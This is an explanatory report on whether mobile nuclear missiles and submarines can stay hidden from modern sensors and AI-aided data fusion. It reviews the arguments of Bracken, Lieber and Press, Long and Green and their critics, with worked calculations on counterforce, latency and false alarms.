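# Can mobile nuclear missiles still be hidden? Paul Bracken, Lieber and Press, and their critics

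## Why states hide nuclear missiles, and what the dispute is about

A mobile missile travels on, and fires from, a road vehicle called a launcher. Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear missiles of this kind. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons on submarines. Both trucks and submarines protect weapons by making them hard to find. An enemy cannot destroy a weapon it cannot find, so the weapon will still be there to strike back. For decades, most strategists thought such forces were nearly invulnerable. Over the past ten years or so, a number of American scholars have argued that this confidence is out of date because new sensors, and software that sorts their data, are exposing forces that states could once hide. This report calls that claim the transparency revolution. Other analysts think the hider will keep the advantage.

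Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) is one of the fullest arguments about road vehicles in particular. Bracken is a scholar of strategy and technology at the Yale School of Management and wrote a well-known 1983 book on nuclear command and control, the organisations and communications through which leaders direct their nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by retaliation

The theory behind hidden missiles is that a government will not launch a nuclear attack if it expects a devastating one in return. For it to expect this, enough of the victim's weapons have to survive the first attack. In a 2023 symposium paper, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the Dartmouth political scientist Daryl Press writes that a state must be able to absorb the enemy's attack and then inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. The weapons a state expects to have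 left for retaliation are its second-strike force.

An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation therefore has to target the weapons themselves rather than cities. Strategists call this counterforce. A counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate is called a disarming strike.

Press gives physical reasons why a disarming strike is so hard to carry out. Nuclear weapons are small, which makes them easy to hide. Each one does enormous damage, so an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. Missile defences are imperfect, so any warhead that survives the strike will probably reach its target. Destroying 90 percent of an enemy's tanks would be a great success for an air campaign, but destroying 90 percent of a hundred warheads would leave ten, enough to destroy ten cities.

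Specialists have never agreed on how certain retaliation has to be. Those whom Press calls optimists think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, since a small chance of losing a few cities will stop almost any rational leader. The pessimists answer that retaliation should be assured, because deterrence also has to work in the worst circumstances, against an enemy who is enraged or desperate. Nearly all governments have sided with the pessimists when it comes to their own forces. China was the exception for years, but Press thinks that it too is now building an arsenal that could retaliate with certainty. In the hunt for launchers, optimists think that finding most of an enemy's missiles changes rather little, while pessimists are alarmed long before the search is complete.

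Whether missiles can be hidden also affects politics short of war, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss in an 80,000 Hours interview released in 2026. Once two states can each retaliate, they argue, a quarrel between them depends less on which is stronger and more on which will run the greater risk. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over anything that Moscow cares about deeply enough. A state that could reliably disarm its rival would not face that limit. Even the suspicion that a rival has this ability does harm, because a government that fears a disarming strike will, Press expects, build more weapons and hold them at higher alert.

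### Hardening and concealment

A state can protect a missile by making it hard to destroy or hard to find. Press and Keir Lieber, a political scientist at Georgetown, call these methods hardening and concealment in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their 2017 policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center. They add a third method, redundancy, which means owning many weapons of several types. This protects the arsenal as a whole but not any single missile.

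The standard hardened weapon is a missile in a silo, a reinforced shaft in the ground. Silos are easy to find because they do not move and satellites have photographed the territory of rival powers since 1960. When China began digging large numbers of new silos, outside observers knew about it by 2021. Silos were safe because they were strong. A nuclear warhead had to land very close to destroy one, and for most of the Cold War long-range missiles were too inaccurate to do that reliably. Missiles have since become far more accurate, so the strength of silos now protects them less.

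The only other option for a government with vulnerable silos is to fire its missiles before the incoming warheads land. The United States keeps this option open, but it works only if the president decides within minutes, relying on warning systems that might be wrong. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, describes hidden forces as an insurance policy, because submarines in the deep ocean can retaliate whatever happens to the missiles on land, so leaders don't have to rush to launch.

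Mobile launchers and missile submarines rely on concealment instead of the protection a silo gives. A launcher is a large truck that can't carry a silo's worth of concrete, so a nuclear explosion that a silo would survive can wreck it. A submarine is similarly fragile once an enemy knows where it is, but it is easier to hide. Seawater blocks radar, and American missile submarines can roam almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Launchers have less room, but they can hide in forests and tunnels and use the cover of bad weather and night.

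States have mixed these methods according to geography and politics. Russia and China are land powers, and Gottemoeller points out that it is much easier to get an order to a truck than to a submerged submarine. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers but no road-mobile nuclear missiles, because, Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview, Americans would not tolerate them on the highways. Bracken writes that since the 1990s mobile missiles have become the preferred nuclear weapon of nearly every country except the United States, because precision weapons had made fixed sites too easy to hit. That claim is too sweeping, since Britain relies on submarines alone, but his reason fits Russia, China and North Korea well enough.

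A mobile launcher is hidden only after it has left its peacetime base, a step called dispersal. Inside the base it is easy to find and destroy. Fetter and Sankaran worry particularly about the moment of dispersal, because even an attacker who could never follow launchers around the countryside might see them preparing to leave and conclude that the time to strike is now.

### What an attacker would have to do

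To destroy a hidden missile, an attacker has to complete several tasks. It first has to detect an object, then distinguish a launcher from an ordinary truck or a decoy, which is a false target that the defender has built or simulated to look like the real one. It then has to track the launcher, because a known position starts to become outdated as soon as the vehicle moves. The delay between observing a target and being able to act on the observation is called latency. Finally, the attacker has to strike in time, and an intercontinental missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran treat these tasks as separate, and success at one does not ensure success at the next, so sharper images do not help much if the launcher has left by the time a warhead lands.

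The attacker also has to do this for nearly every weapon at once, because the first explosions would warn the rest of the force. Lalwani says in the 80,000 Hours interview that a full disarming strike would have to hit the launchers and the rest of the enemy's arsenal at the same time.

Some invented numbers show how demanding that is. Suppose an enemy has 50 launchers, and the attacker succeeds at each of the four jobs 90 percent of the time. The chance of destroying any one launcher is then

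0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so about 17 of the 50 survive. To have even odds of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a success rate of about 98.6 percent per launcher, which works out at roughly 99.7 percent for each job. This assumes that failures are independent of one another, and real ones would not be. A decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it everywhere. That makes a clean sweep likelier than the multiplication suggests, but it makes a wholesale miss likelier too.

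Worse, the attacker has no good way of learning its own success rate, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Fetter and Sankaran add that a defender may hold back its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so that tracking software is first tested against them in a war.

The attacker's task is less hopeless than this suggests, because destroying weapons is only one way to prevent retaliation. An attacker could also try to cut the communications that carry the launch order, or to shoot down the missiles that survive. Retaliation also takes several steps, as the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter insisted early in the Cold War, and it can fail at any of them. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) therefore defines counterforce to include an attack that destroys most of an arsenal and relies on other means to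 disable or absorb the rest. Under that definition, an imperfect search for launchers can still be very useful.

### Are hidden forces vulnerable, and is that new?

Writers on this subject often confuse the question of whether an attacker can find and destroy hidden forces with the question of whether any such ability is new. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, and a reader who assumes it does will misread Long and Green.

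"Stalking the Secure Second Strike", by Austin Long and Brendan Green, argues that second-strike forces "have been far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to ...", both during the Cold War and after it. Long and Green are sometimes counted among the skeptics of hunting hidden forces, but what they doubt is that this vulnerability is new. On their account, the United States was already tracking Soviet submarines with great success decades ago and had at least some success against mobile missiles. They also think that American capabilities have improved a good deal since, and they present their history as reinforcing the work of Lieber and Press. They expressly take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any given date. Winter-Levy, summarising their work in the 80,000 Hours interview, says that the American advantage at sea never came near to permitting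 a complete disarming strike. He may well be right, but this is his own judgment rather than a finding of the article.

Lieber and Press answer yes to both questions, though they qualify the first answer. They write that finding concealed forces "remains a major challenge", but that hiding is becoming harder than ever and weaker nuclear states will struggle to keep their arsenals safe. They are less consistent about whether this is new than the phrase "new era" in the title of their 2017 article suggests. The brief describes disarming attacks as nearly impossible for much of the nuclear age, but also reports that the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine.

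Bracken also thinks that mobile missiles are becoming vulnerable, because many sensors can now be combined with AI and commercial data technology. By 2016 he was already making this argument in *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles*. He considers these methods new because Cold War reconnaissance was only intermittent, but he describes a plausible first-strike threat as "returning in a way not seen since the 1980s".

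Gottemoeller thinks the vulnerability lies mostly in the future. She expects the hidden forces of all five long-established nuclear powers, including submarines, to become findable at about the same time, 20 or 25 years from when she wrote. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is concerned with a one-sided case, in which one state gains such a large lead in AI that its rival can no longer count on being able to retaliate.

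The remaining authors doubt, to varying degrees, that mobile missiles are becoming vulnerable. Fetter and Sankaran accept that a combination of emerging technologies could endanger them, but expect a capable defender to counter it and think any state is unlikely to gain a lasting advantage. In his MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), Thomas MacDonald examines one method, radar satellites, and concludes that a system able to track launchers would be extremely expensive and vulnerable to cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end deterrence, but allow that one side might gain a temporary advantage. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue more narrowly that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid grounds for thinking that American missile submarines are at risk, an objection that is compatible with North Korean launchers being vulnerable.

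Some of this disagreement comes from the word "vulnerable". Long and Green use it for forces that an enemy can find and follow far more often than their owners assume. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who reject it, take it to mean that an attack would miss almost nothing, so both pairs can be right about the same arsenal. The answer also depends on whose arsenal it is. Fetter and Sankaran base their conclusion on technologically advanced rivals, each able to counter the other's innovations. Long and Green stress that most of the nuclear adversaries the United States might face today are much less capable than the Soviet Union was, and a search that would have failed against Soviet forces might succeed against a small country with few launchers and weak air defences.

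## Bracken's argument from North Korea's mobile missiles

North Korea is the obvious example of a small country with few launchers, and Bracken returns to it throughout *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). The report's two premises come from his 2016 *Orbis* article, *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability*: mobile missiles have always had serious weaknesses that nobody has fixed, and an enemy can now exploit those weaknesses by using AI to combine many ordinary sources of data.

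Bracken's argument must depend mostly on the second premise, because Iraq's launchers had the old weaknesses in 1991 and, by his own account, American and Israeli forces could not find them before they fired.

### The old weaknesses

Bracken complains that people picture mobile missiles as they appear in parade videos, where the road is strong, the missile carries no nuclear warhead and no support trucks follow. He thinks "portable" would describe the largest missiles better than "mobile", because the launcher for a long-range missile is so big and heavy that many roads and bridges cannot carry it, and it may get stuck in soft ground. An enemy would therefore have to search far less than North Korea's total area.

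Mobile missiles also need far more communication than missiles in silos. A silo crew needs only the order to fire, which can travel by buried cable. A mobile crew has to know where to go, when and by which route, and it needs new targeting data as it moves. Much of this has to go by radio, which an enemy can overhear. Breakdowns add to the traffic, and Bracken expects many breakdowns because exercises are expensive and poor countries will hold too few. Crews with little practice will keep calling headquarters to ask what to do.

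Mobile launchers lack a silo's protection, so an attacker who knows only roughly where one is may still be able to destroy it with a weapon that covers a wide area.

Most countries also store nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, to guard against accidents, theft and mutiny. Two convoys, with separate guards and chains of command, then have to meet in the field. Bracken goes further and writes that no country now mounts warheads on its mobile missiles in peacetime. He is wrong about Russia, whose mobile intercontinental missiles go on road patrol with their warheads aboard. The claim is more plausible for North Korea, where moving the warheads separately would give an enemy more to see.

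In his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken notes that the strategist Herman Kahn was already writing about the problems of mobile systems in 1960. He also treats the American decision to do without mobile missiles as evidence of how serious these problems are, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. The United States fielded mobile nuclear missiles in Europe in the 1980s. It also chose a mobile scheme for its MX missile, and Bracken himself attributes the cancellation of that scheme to cost and political resistance in Utah. And a country with a large submarine force has less need for missiles on trucks, so it can reject them over problems that another country might accept.

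### Touchpoints and the value chain

Marketers use "touchpoint" for any contact between a company and a customer, such as a website visit or a conversation with a shop assistant. In Bracken's version, the missile is the customer and a foreign intelligence service is the company. A satellite photograph of a launcher and an intercepted call from one of its mechanics are both touchpoints.

Bracken's diagram contains twenty touchpoints, though elsewhere he speaks of at least 25. Only four of the twenty existed in the Cold War. The touchpoints include pictures from above, cameras and other sensors on the ground, phone and radio traffic, data from hacked computers, reports from spies, and whatever civilians post online. Many involve the people and vehicles around the missile rather than the missile itself. Bracken guesses that a North Korean or Pakistani missile programme might employ 20,000 people,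 and a database of that many people would be tiny by commercial standards. Citing American figures, he says an intelligence service can already process 500 million call and message records to follow about 50 terrorism suspects.

Bracken sums up the change in the phrase "faster, cheaper, and better". Tracking is faster because data now arrive as events happen, whereas Cold War photographs had to be developed and intercepts translated. It is cheaper because businesses have already paid to develop most of the technology. It is better because several kinds of evidence together give a more accurate estimate of a position than any one of them. Bracken puts most weight on this last point, which requires AI because no staff of human analysts could combine so many streams of data in time.

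Collecting data is only the beginning. A value chain, in business schools, is the series of linked activities through which a firm delivers a product. Bracken's chain for hunting missiles has five steps, and a North Korean alert shows how they would fit together:

1. **Collection.** Phone traffic near a missile base rises, and a satellite photographs vehicles outside it.
2. **Fusion.** Software combines the reports into one picture and directs more searching to the area.
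3. **Assessment.** Officers and political leaders judge whether they are watching an exercise, a bluff or preparations for war.
4. **Distribution.** The location goes to the forces that might have to act on it.
5. **Operations.** These may be a strike, but also a higher state of readiness or a public warning.

Bracken has a good example of what happens when information isn't distributed. In 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. Part of the US Navy had kept the ship's position to itself. The alert aircraft in the area were fitted for nuclear bombs, and commanders took 24 hours to find others, by which time it was too late.

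Assessment creates a harder problem. President Eisenhower insisted on approving every U-2 spy plane flight over the Soviet Union, and Bracken thinks political leaders need a similar role in the new chain. He recognizes that every human check adds delay, which the chain is meant to remove, but he does not resolve this conflict.

Bracken presented these business frameworks to a military audience in the National Defense University's *Spotlight Webinar* (2020), a few months before the report came out. The frameworks direct attention to the links between sensors and weapons, which a comparison of individual technologies would miss, but they don't show that the links will work reliably. A shop can profit from its touchpoints even if most customers ignore its coupons, but a country attempting a disarming strike could lose a city to a single launcher it missed.

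### What a shorter delay is worth

Bracken's best numerical example concerns latency. By the early 2000s, he writes, American cruise missiles were so accurate that another metre or two of precision was hardly worth having. Yet in Afghanistan it took 24 to 48 hours to get a missile to a target after finding it, partly because officials in Washington had to review the risk to civilians. By then the target had often left. Simpler procedures and automated checks cut the time between finding a target and firing to an hour or less, which increased the missile's usefulness more than any improvement to the missile itself.

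The value of this against a moving vehicle follows from geometry. If a launcher can travel in any direction at speed *v*, then after a delay *t* it may be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

The area grows with the square of the delay, so it is 576 (24²) times as large after 24 hours as after one hour, and 2,304 (48²) times as large after 48 hours.

Real launchers have less freedom to move. At an assumed 20 kilometres an hour, the circle to be searched covers about 1,260 square kilometres after one hour and 724,000 after 24. The larger area is six times the size of North Korea, so the border alone reduces the ratio from 576 to below 100. Roads reduce it further. On a single road without junctions, the length to be searched grows in proportion to the delay, so it is 24 times as long after 24 hours as after one. A road network falls somewhere between these cases, and crews also have to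 stop. Searching after one hour instead of 24 still makes the search area much smaller, but by far less than a factor of 576.

The Afghan case is also weaker evidence about launchers than it seems, because much of the delay there was bureaucratic and officials could remove it by changing their own procedures. The United States has no such control over North Korea's concealment. Bracken's hour also ends when the missile is fired, so it doesn't include the flight time. This is why he wants tracking that continues until impact and weapons that arrive quickly, such as hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre.

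### What the argument leaves out

Despite his slogan, Bracken doesn't predict a breakthrough sensor, and he thinks one that can see through everything will probably never exist. In his view, buying more drones and satellite pictures would find only an occasional missile, by luck. To do better, a government would have to build the whole chain deliberately, and any real chance of success "must be based on years of collection and analysis" of how the particular force behaves.

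That last condition makes North Korea an awkward case for him. Its small size and poor roads suit his first premise well, but much of his second premise comes from rich, connected societies where street cameras and phone apps are common. He concedes that camera networks thin out away from cities. He counts 5 million mobile phones in North Korea and plausibly expects young soldiers to carry them against orders. Still, few North Koreans own cars and hardly any can use the global internet, so an intelligence service would have far less everyday data there than in China.

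The larger gap is that Bracken gives no detection rate for launchers, no false alarm rate and no estimate of how many missiles would survive an attack. Even a low false alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and 20,000 other heavy trucks, and software correctly flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other trucks. It would produce about 48 correct alarms and 200 false ones.

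If analysts add a second source that is just as good and count only the vehicles that both sources flag, about 45 launchers remain on the list and the false alarms fall from 200 to 2, provided the sources' errors are independent. This is the best case for fusion, and it shows why Bracken may be right that several mediocre sensors can beat one excellent sensor. However, the list now misses five launchers instead of two or three, and the result depends heavily on independence. Bracken observes that a traffic jam shows up first on cameras and then as a burst of phone calls, and he regards such correlations as useful clues. For someone hunting launchers, two correlated signals could just as well be false alarms with the same harmless cause.

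A model that he recommends makes the missing figures harder to excuse. Max-min theory, which the mathematician John Danskin set out in a 1967 book, treats an arms race as a sequence of investments. The hider chooses a force, and the hunter observes the choice and then buys whatever will leave the fewest weapons intact. Some invented numbers of surviving missiles show why the order matters:

| | Hunter invests in cameras | Hunter invests in interception |
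|---|---:|---:|
| **Hider invests in decoys** | 20 | 5 |
| **Hider invests in quieter communications** | 5 | 20 |

Five missiles survive if the hider has to commit first, because the hunter can then choose the best response, and 20 survive if the hunter has to commit first. Bracken says North Korea built its force first and the United States responded, which favours the hunter. But he also expects North Korea to respond in turn, and the model doesn't determine who will have moved last when a crisis comes. Using the model also requires entries for the table, which Bracken doesn't supply.

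Lieber and Press published calculations on North Korea three years before the 2020 report. The report does not mention them, Long or Green, although their work bears directly on the figures and history that Bracken's argument relies on.

### Whether to disperse

In a crisis, North Korea would have to either leave its launchers exposed in their bases or disperse them. The United States might see dispersal as preparation for an attack and strike first. Bracken calls dispersal the most provocative decision a leader would ever make, and says that no country has ever fully carried it out.

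Bracken thinks conventional weapons make the problem worse, because an attacker who can destroy launchers without nuclear weapons, and with relatively few civilian deaths, may be more tempted to try. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, he imagines an attacker striking first with conventional weapons and then with nuclear ones if those fail, or pausing to demand surrender.

Bracken describes the choice without numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how better tracking changes it. Suppose North Korea's leader sees a 5 percent chance of an American attack if the launchers stay put, and a 90 percent chance that such an attack would disarm him. His risk of being disarmed is 4.5 percent. Dispersing the launchers triples the chance of attack to 15 percent but cuts the attack's chance of success to 20 percent, so the risk falls to 3 percent and dispersal is safer. If better tracking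 then raises the chance of success against dispersed launchers to 60 percent, dispersal still makes an attack more likely but protects the launchers less, and the risk becomes 9 percent, twice that of staying put.

A leader in that position might plan to fire on warning instead. Bracken believes North Korea has already hinted at this by testing a missile in 2007 moments after the United States launched a space shuttle, though the timing is the only evidence he offers.

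Bracken doesn't expect most crises to get that far. A government might move a few launchers, perhaps without warheads, so that foreign intelligence would notice and its rival would back down. He reports that South Africa made a similar plan in the 1980s to move its six bombs so that the United States would detect them. Movements of this sort, he writes, "are more likely than actual strikes, yet receive far less attention". This seems right, and it undercuts the usual reply that Kim Jong Un would never be mad enough to start a nuclear war, because he could cause a very dangerous crisis without intending to start a war.

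The nearest precedent Bracken describes is the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States put some nuclear bombers in the air and scattered others to civilian airfields, including Boston's. The Soviet Union did not attack, but it could not locate the scattered bombers. An opponent that could see where North Korea's launchers had gone would be more tempted to attack.

Signalling also complicates the hunt in a way that Bracken does not pursue. If North Korea staged some of its missile movements for foreign satellites, software trained on years of observations will have learned partly from those staged movements.

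### More missiles, false data and restraint

Bracken expects threatened states to respond mainly by building more missiles. An attack that destroys 95 percent of a force leaves one missile out of 20 but five out of 100. He cites a 2019 American intelligence forecast that China would double its nuclear arsenal within a decade, and suggests that Beijing may have understood what the new tracking can do. China's expansion since then fits his prediction, though a government might want more warheads for other reasons.

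He also expects decoys and false data. He names one method, the generative adversarial network, in which one AI system produces fakes and another, trained against it, tries to detect them. A state could use such fakes to mislead the hunter's software about where its missiles are and how ready they are to fire. Bracken doubts that generals would rely on deception alone, since extra missiles are easier to trust. In *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*, an essay for The Strategy Bridge, he argues that a government can never be sure its deception works, because the enemy may have discovered the plan.

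Some people think deception will defeat the systems that hunt for mobile missiles. Bracken replies that people said the same of spy satellites in the 1950s, and that the argument had no effect. His reply is convincing as a prediction that governments will build these systems anyway, but it is a poor reason to think the systems will find launchers. Satellites did find silos and airfields, but by his own account mobile targets remained beyond reach for decades afterwards. He also describes how India hid its preparations for nuclear tests in 1998 from American intelligence by putting its physicists in false beards and hats and keeping the car park at the site from filling up. Bracken answers that face recognition could now expose such a trick. That may be true, but India would presumably try a different trick today.

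Bracken's recommendations are modest for such an alarming report. He places the American effort to find North Korea's missiles on a spectrum. At one end, the United States does not try to find them and accepts that each country can devastate the other, which he thinks would severely restrict what the United States could do in East Asia. At the other end, it does all it can to find them, and China and Russia conclude that the same technology could find their missiles too. He rejects both extremes but does not say where between them to stop. He wants political leaders to make that choice, because the programme is now growing from the bottom up as military organisations solve their immediate problems.

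A treaty would be hard to write. Bracken notes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay that Cold War negotiators could limit missiles and enriched uranium because these had no commercial market, whereas cameras and data analysis are central to modern business. He puts more hope in the kind of restraint the superpowers sometimes showed, such as leaving each other's warning satellites alone. The United States didn't turn from building up its forces towards arms control until the mid-1960s, and Bracken would like governments to start discussing the long-term dangers several years sooner this time. He borrows Kahn's idea that arms control can at least gain time, even before anyone knows how to use that time, and admits that he is writing "without offering ideas or strategies for preventing" the spread of this technology into nuclear rivalry.

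## Lieber and Press's calculations and Long and Green's Cold War record

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press supply some of the numbers missing from Bracken's argument. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (*International Security*, 2017), they calculate how reliably American missiles could destroy hardened targets and how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could watch. The road calculation is much less solid, but it matters more for mobile missiles.

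### How accuracy undermined hardening

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. The lethal radius is the distance within which an explosion destroys a given target. If the missile works properly, its chance of destroying the target is

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

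When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is 50 percent. Halving the CEP makes the ratio 2 and its square 4, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. Doubling the lethal radius would do the same, but it takes a warhead with eight times the yield, because the radius grows only with the cube root of yield, as Press notes in his 2023 paper.

Lieber and Press apply the formula to a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times normal air pressure. The CEP of the Minuteman III, America's land-based missile, reportedly fell from 183 metres in 1985 to 120 in 2017. They also use the traditional assumption that one missile in five malfunctions. A lethal radius of about 233 metres reproduces their results:

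1985: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^((233 ÷ 183)²)) ≈ 0.54

2017: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^((233 ÷ 120)²)) ≈ 0.74

Submarine missiles' chance of destroying a silo rose far more, from 9 percent to 80 percent with the W88, the more powerful of their two warheads. In 1985 these missiles could destroy cities but few silos, so the improvement added hundreds of warheads to the American counterforce arsenal.

In 1985, even two warheads per silo would have left 42 of 200 silos standing. A third would have added little, because a warhead that misses throws up a cloud of dust that can destroy the ones behind it, an effect planners call fratricide. Accurate missiles rarely miss, and a warhead that malfunctions and never reaches the target area raises no dust there. Lieber and Press conclude that an attacker can now send three warheads at each silo, and that three W88s per silo, on missiles with 90 percent reliability, would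 be expected to destroy all 200.

That result is an average, rounded to a whole number. Even if failures are independent, three warheads that each succeed 90 percent of the time will all fail at one silo in a thousand, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one of 200 silos survives. The attack would take 600 W88s, but the United States reportedly had 384 in 2016. Lieber and Press suggest adding the more numerous W76 warheads, which a new fuse has made much more effective against silos. They offer the model as evidence of a trend and acknowledge that it leaves out, among other things, the possibility that the victim launches before the warheads land.

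In 2018 two MIT researchers, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald (who later wrote the thesis on radar satellites), wrote to the newsletter *Physics and Society* to question how much better accuracy matters. They pointed out that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos, and that both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press replied that many countries keep their mobile launchers in hardened shelters in peacetime. These are weaker than silos, and accurate missiles can destroy them too. Better accuracy therefore threatens mobile missiles only while they are in their shelters, which gives their owner another reason to disperse them early in a crisis.

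### Fewer deaths from smaller weapons

Accuracy also lets an attacker use much smaller warheads. Lieber and Press compared two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea, whose locations they invented because the real ones are secret. The first used ten W88s of 455 kilotons each, exploding at ground level and throwing up large amounts of radioactive dust. The second used twenty B61 bombs of 0.3 kilotons each, exploding high enough to produce little fallout. Each attack had a better than 95 percent chance of destroying any given site.

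According to US Defense Department software, the first attack would kill millions across the Korean peninsula. The second would kill about as many as a conventional operation, provided the sites were outside cities. Its total explosive power is less than a seven-hundredth of the first attack's. Lieber and Press think the lower death toll removes one inhibition against a disarming strike, since a leader may hesitate to kill millions of civilians even if no retaliation follows.

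The comparison counts only deaths from the attack itself, so a single missile fired in retaliation could overturn it. It also assumes the attacker knows exactly where the targets are. A 0.3-kiloton bomb has to land within metres of a hardened site, and even an unprotected launcher may have driven out of the bomb's lethal radius since it was last seen. The low-casualty attack is therefore most plausible against launchers that haven't dispersed.

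### Watching North Korea's roads

For dispersed launchers, Lieber and Press model an American-led search in wartime. They assume that North Korea keeps its launchers in shelters in peacetime and sends some of them out when a conflict begins. The search uses radar satellites and two kinds of drone:

| Sensor | Share of North Korean roads | How often |
|---|---:|---|
| Radar satellites | 90% on average | As little as 24 minutes between passes |
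| Drones outside North Korean airspace | 54% | Continuously |
| Stealthy drones inside it | 84% | Within five minutes of an alert from another sensor |
| Both kinds of drone | 97% | A mixture of the two |

The 24-minute figure depends on Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel sharing their satellite data during the war. It also looks slightly optimistic, because Lieber and Press count twenty satellites with roughly 2.5 useful passes a day each, which gives an average gap of about 29 minutes.

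The 97 percent figure combines roads that drones outside North Korea watch continuously with roads that only stealthy drones can reach. The stealthy drones can arrive quickly, but they go to check vehicles that something else has already detected. On the roads only they can reach, a launcher may pass unseen unless a satellite is overhead or someone has hidden a sensor nearby.

The assumptions about the defender matter even more. Radar works at night and through cloud, so bad weather does not reduce coverage. The outer drones stay beyond the range of most North Korean air defences. Stealthy drones could be shot down, but the coverage figures do not subtract any losses. The model also includes no decoys, which Lieber and Press discuss separately as something hiders will try and hunters will try to overcome.

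Their analysis is least satisfactory on identification. The satellites can show that a moving vehicle is the size of a truck, and Lieber and Press suggest that this might be enough to justify an attack if North Korea had already used nuclear weapons and the vehicle was near a missile base. A government may behave this way in such a war, but this lowers the standard of proof without making launchers any easier to recognise.

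The model therefore measures how much of the road network is visible. It leaves out launchers in tunnels, and even a launcher in full view may look like any other truck. The figures don't show what share of the launchers an attacker would find, a number also missing from Bracken's report. They do support the more modest conclusion that North Korean crews could no longer drive around their country without considerable risk.

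Lieber and Press warn against applying the results directly to Russia or China, which are larger and better defended. They put the warning in a footnote, and Ludvik (2017), a political scientist at Charles University in Prague, suggests in *Article Review 88* that readers could easily overestimate how vulnerable launchers are.

Carr and MacDonald complained more broadly that the discussion of sensors listed only trends that favoured the hunter, with no comparable analysis of what the hider might do. Lieber and Press had in fact argued that hunters should usually win the contest of countermeasures, because they tend to be richer and because avoiding one sensor often exposes a launcher to another danger. A crew that stops using its radio, for example, is harder to overhear but easier to cut off from its commanders. This argument is fair for North Korea but less persuasive for two rich rivals,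 and Lieber and Press accept that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces safe.

The 2017 model makes almost no use of AI and depends on maps and lines of sight. Press gives AI more weight in his 2023 paper, writing that it is already helping to pick out concealed and moving targets. He mentions the objection that early algorithms were easy to fool but predicts, without giving error rates, that more data and faster processors will make hiding harder.

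### The objection about submarines

Lieber and Press extend their argument from launchers to submarines. In a letter to *International Security*, Snyder and Pelopidas say this step has no "technically valid basis" for the American fleet. Lieber and Press point out that better sonar and computing once helped the United States follow Soviet submarines, and they infer that further advances will help hunters again. Snyder and Pelopidas reply that this assumes the conclusion and ignores physical limits, since even the best computer needs some sound to work with.

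They would start from the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear an American submarine. The noise level is secret, but they cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, the current American missile submarines. That range alone covers a hundredfold difference in sound power, so a public calculation would be rough, though still better than none.

The journal published the letter with a response from Lieber and Press. They had already defended the claim in March 2018, when the physicist Alvin Saperstein argued that the laws of physics would keep submarines safe. They replied that Soviet submarines had not been safe, and that the new American submarines would have to evade whatever sensors rivals developed over the next 30 to 40 years. That reply gives the US Navy good reason to worry, but it doesn't include the detection range that Snyder and Pelopidas ask for. Without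 that range, nobody can say whether the danger to American submarines is serious or remote.

Their objection does not apply to Bracken's argument, which is about missiles on land. Radar reflections, radio calls and the people around a truck reveal its location, and none of these depends on how sound travels in seawater.

### What the United States could track in the Cold War

Lieber and Press take much of their submarine history from Austin Long and Brendan Green, so the two articles are not independent evidence of what happened at sea.

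From the 1950s the United States listened for Soviet submarines with hydrophones, or underwater microphones, placed on the seabed and connected by cable to computers on shore, which picked out the submarines' faint sounds. Aircraft and attack submarines then went to find and follow the vessel. By the 1970s, new attack submarines with better sonar and more computing power had made this much easier. In the periods when American forces trailed the whole Soviet missile fleet, they followed each submarine from port to sea and back. Long and Green quote an admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying that the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were".

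For several years the Soviet Union did not realise how exposed its submarines were. It learned of the problem in the late 1960s and then needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. It built quieter submarines and gave them longer-range missiles, so that they could threaten the United States from protected waters near home. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because a force can go from safe to vulnerable almost overnight without its owner knowing.

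The United States relied more on intercepted signals against missiles on land. Ross (2015), a professor of international affairs at Texas A&M University, writes in *Article Review 41* that Long and Green trace American target intelligence from early spies and spy flights to satellites that collect signals and drones that help map and track mobile missiles. Signals intelligence exploits the weakness Bracken stresses, which is that mobile crews must communicate.

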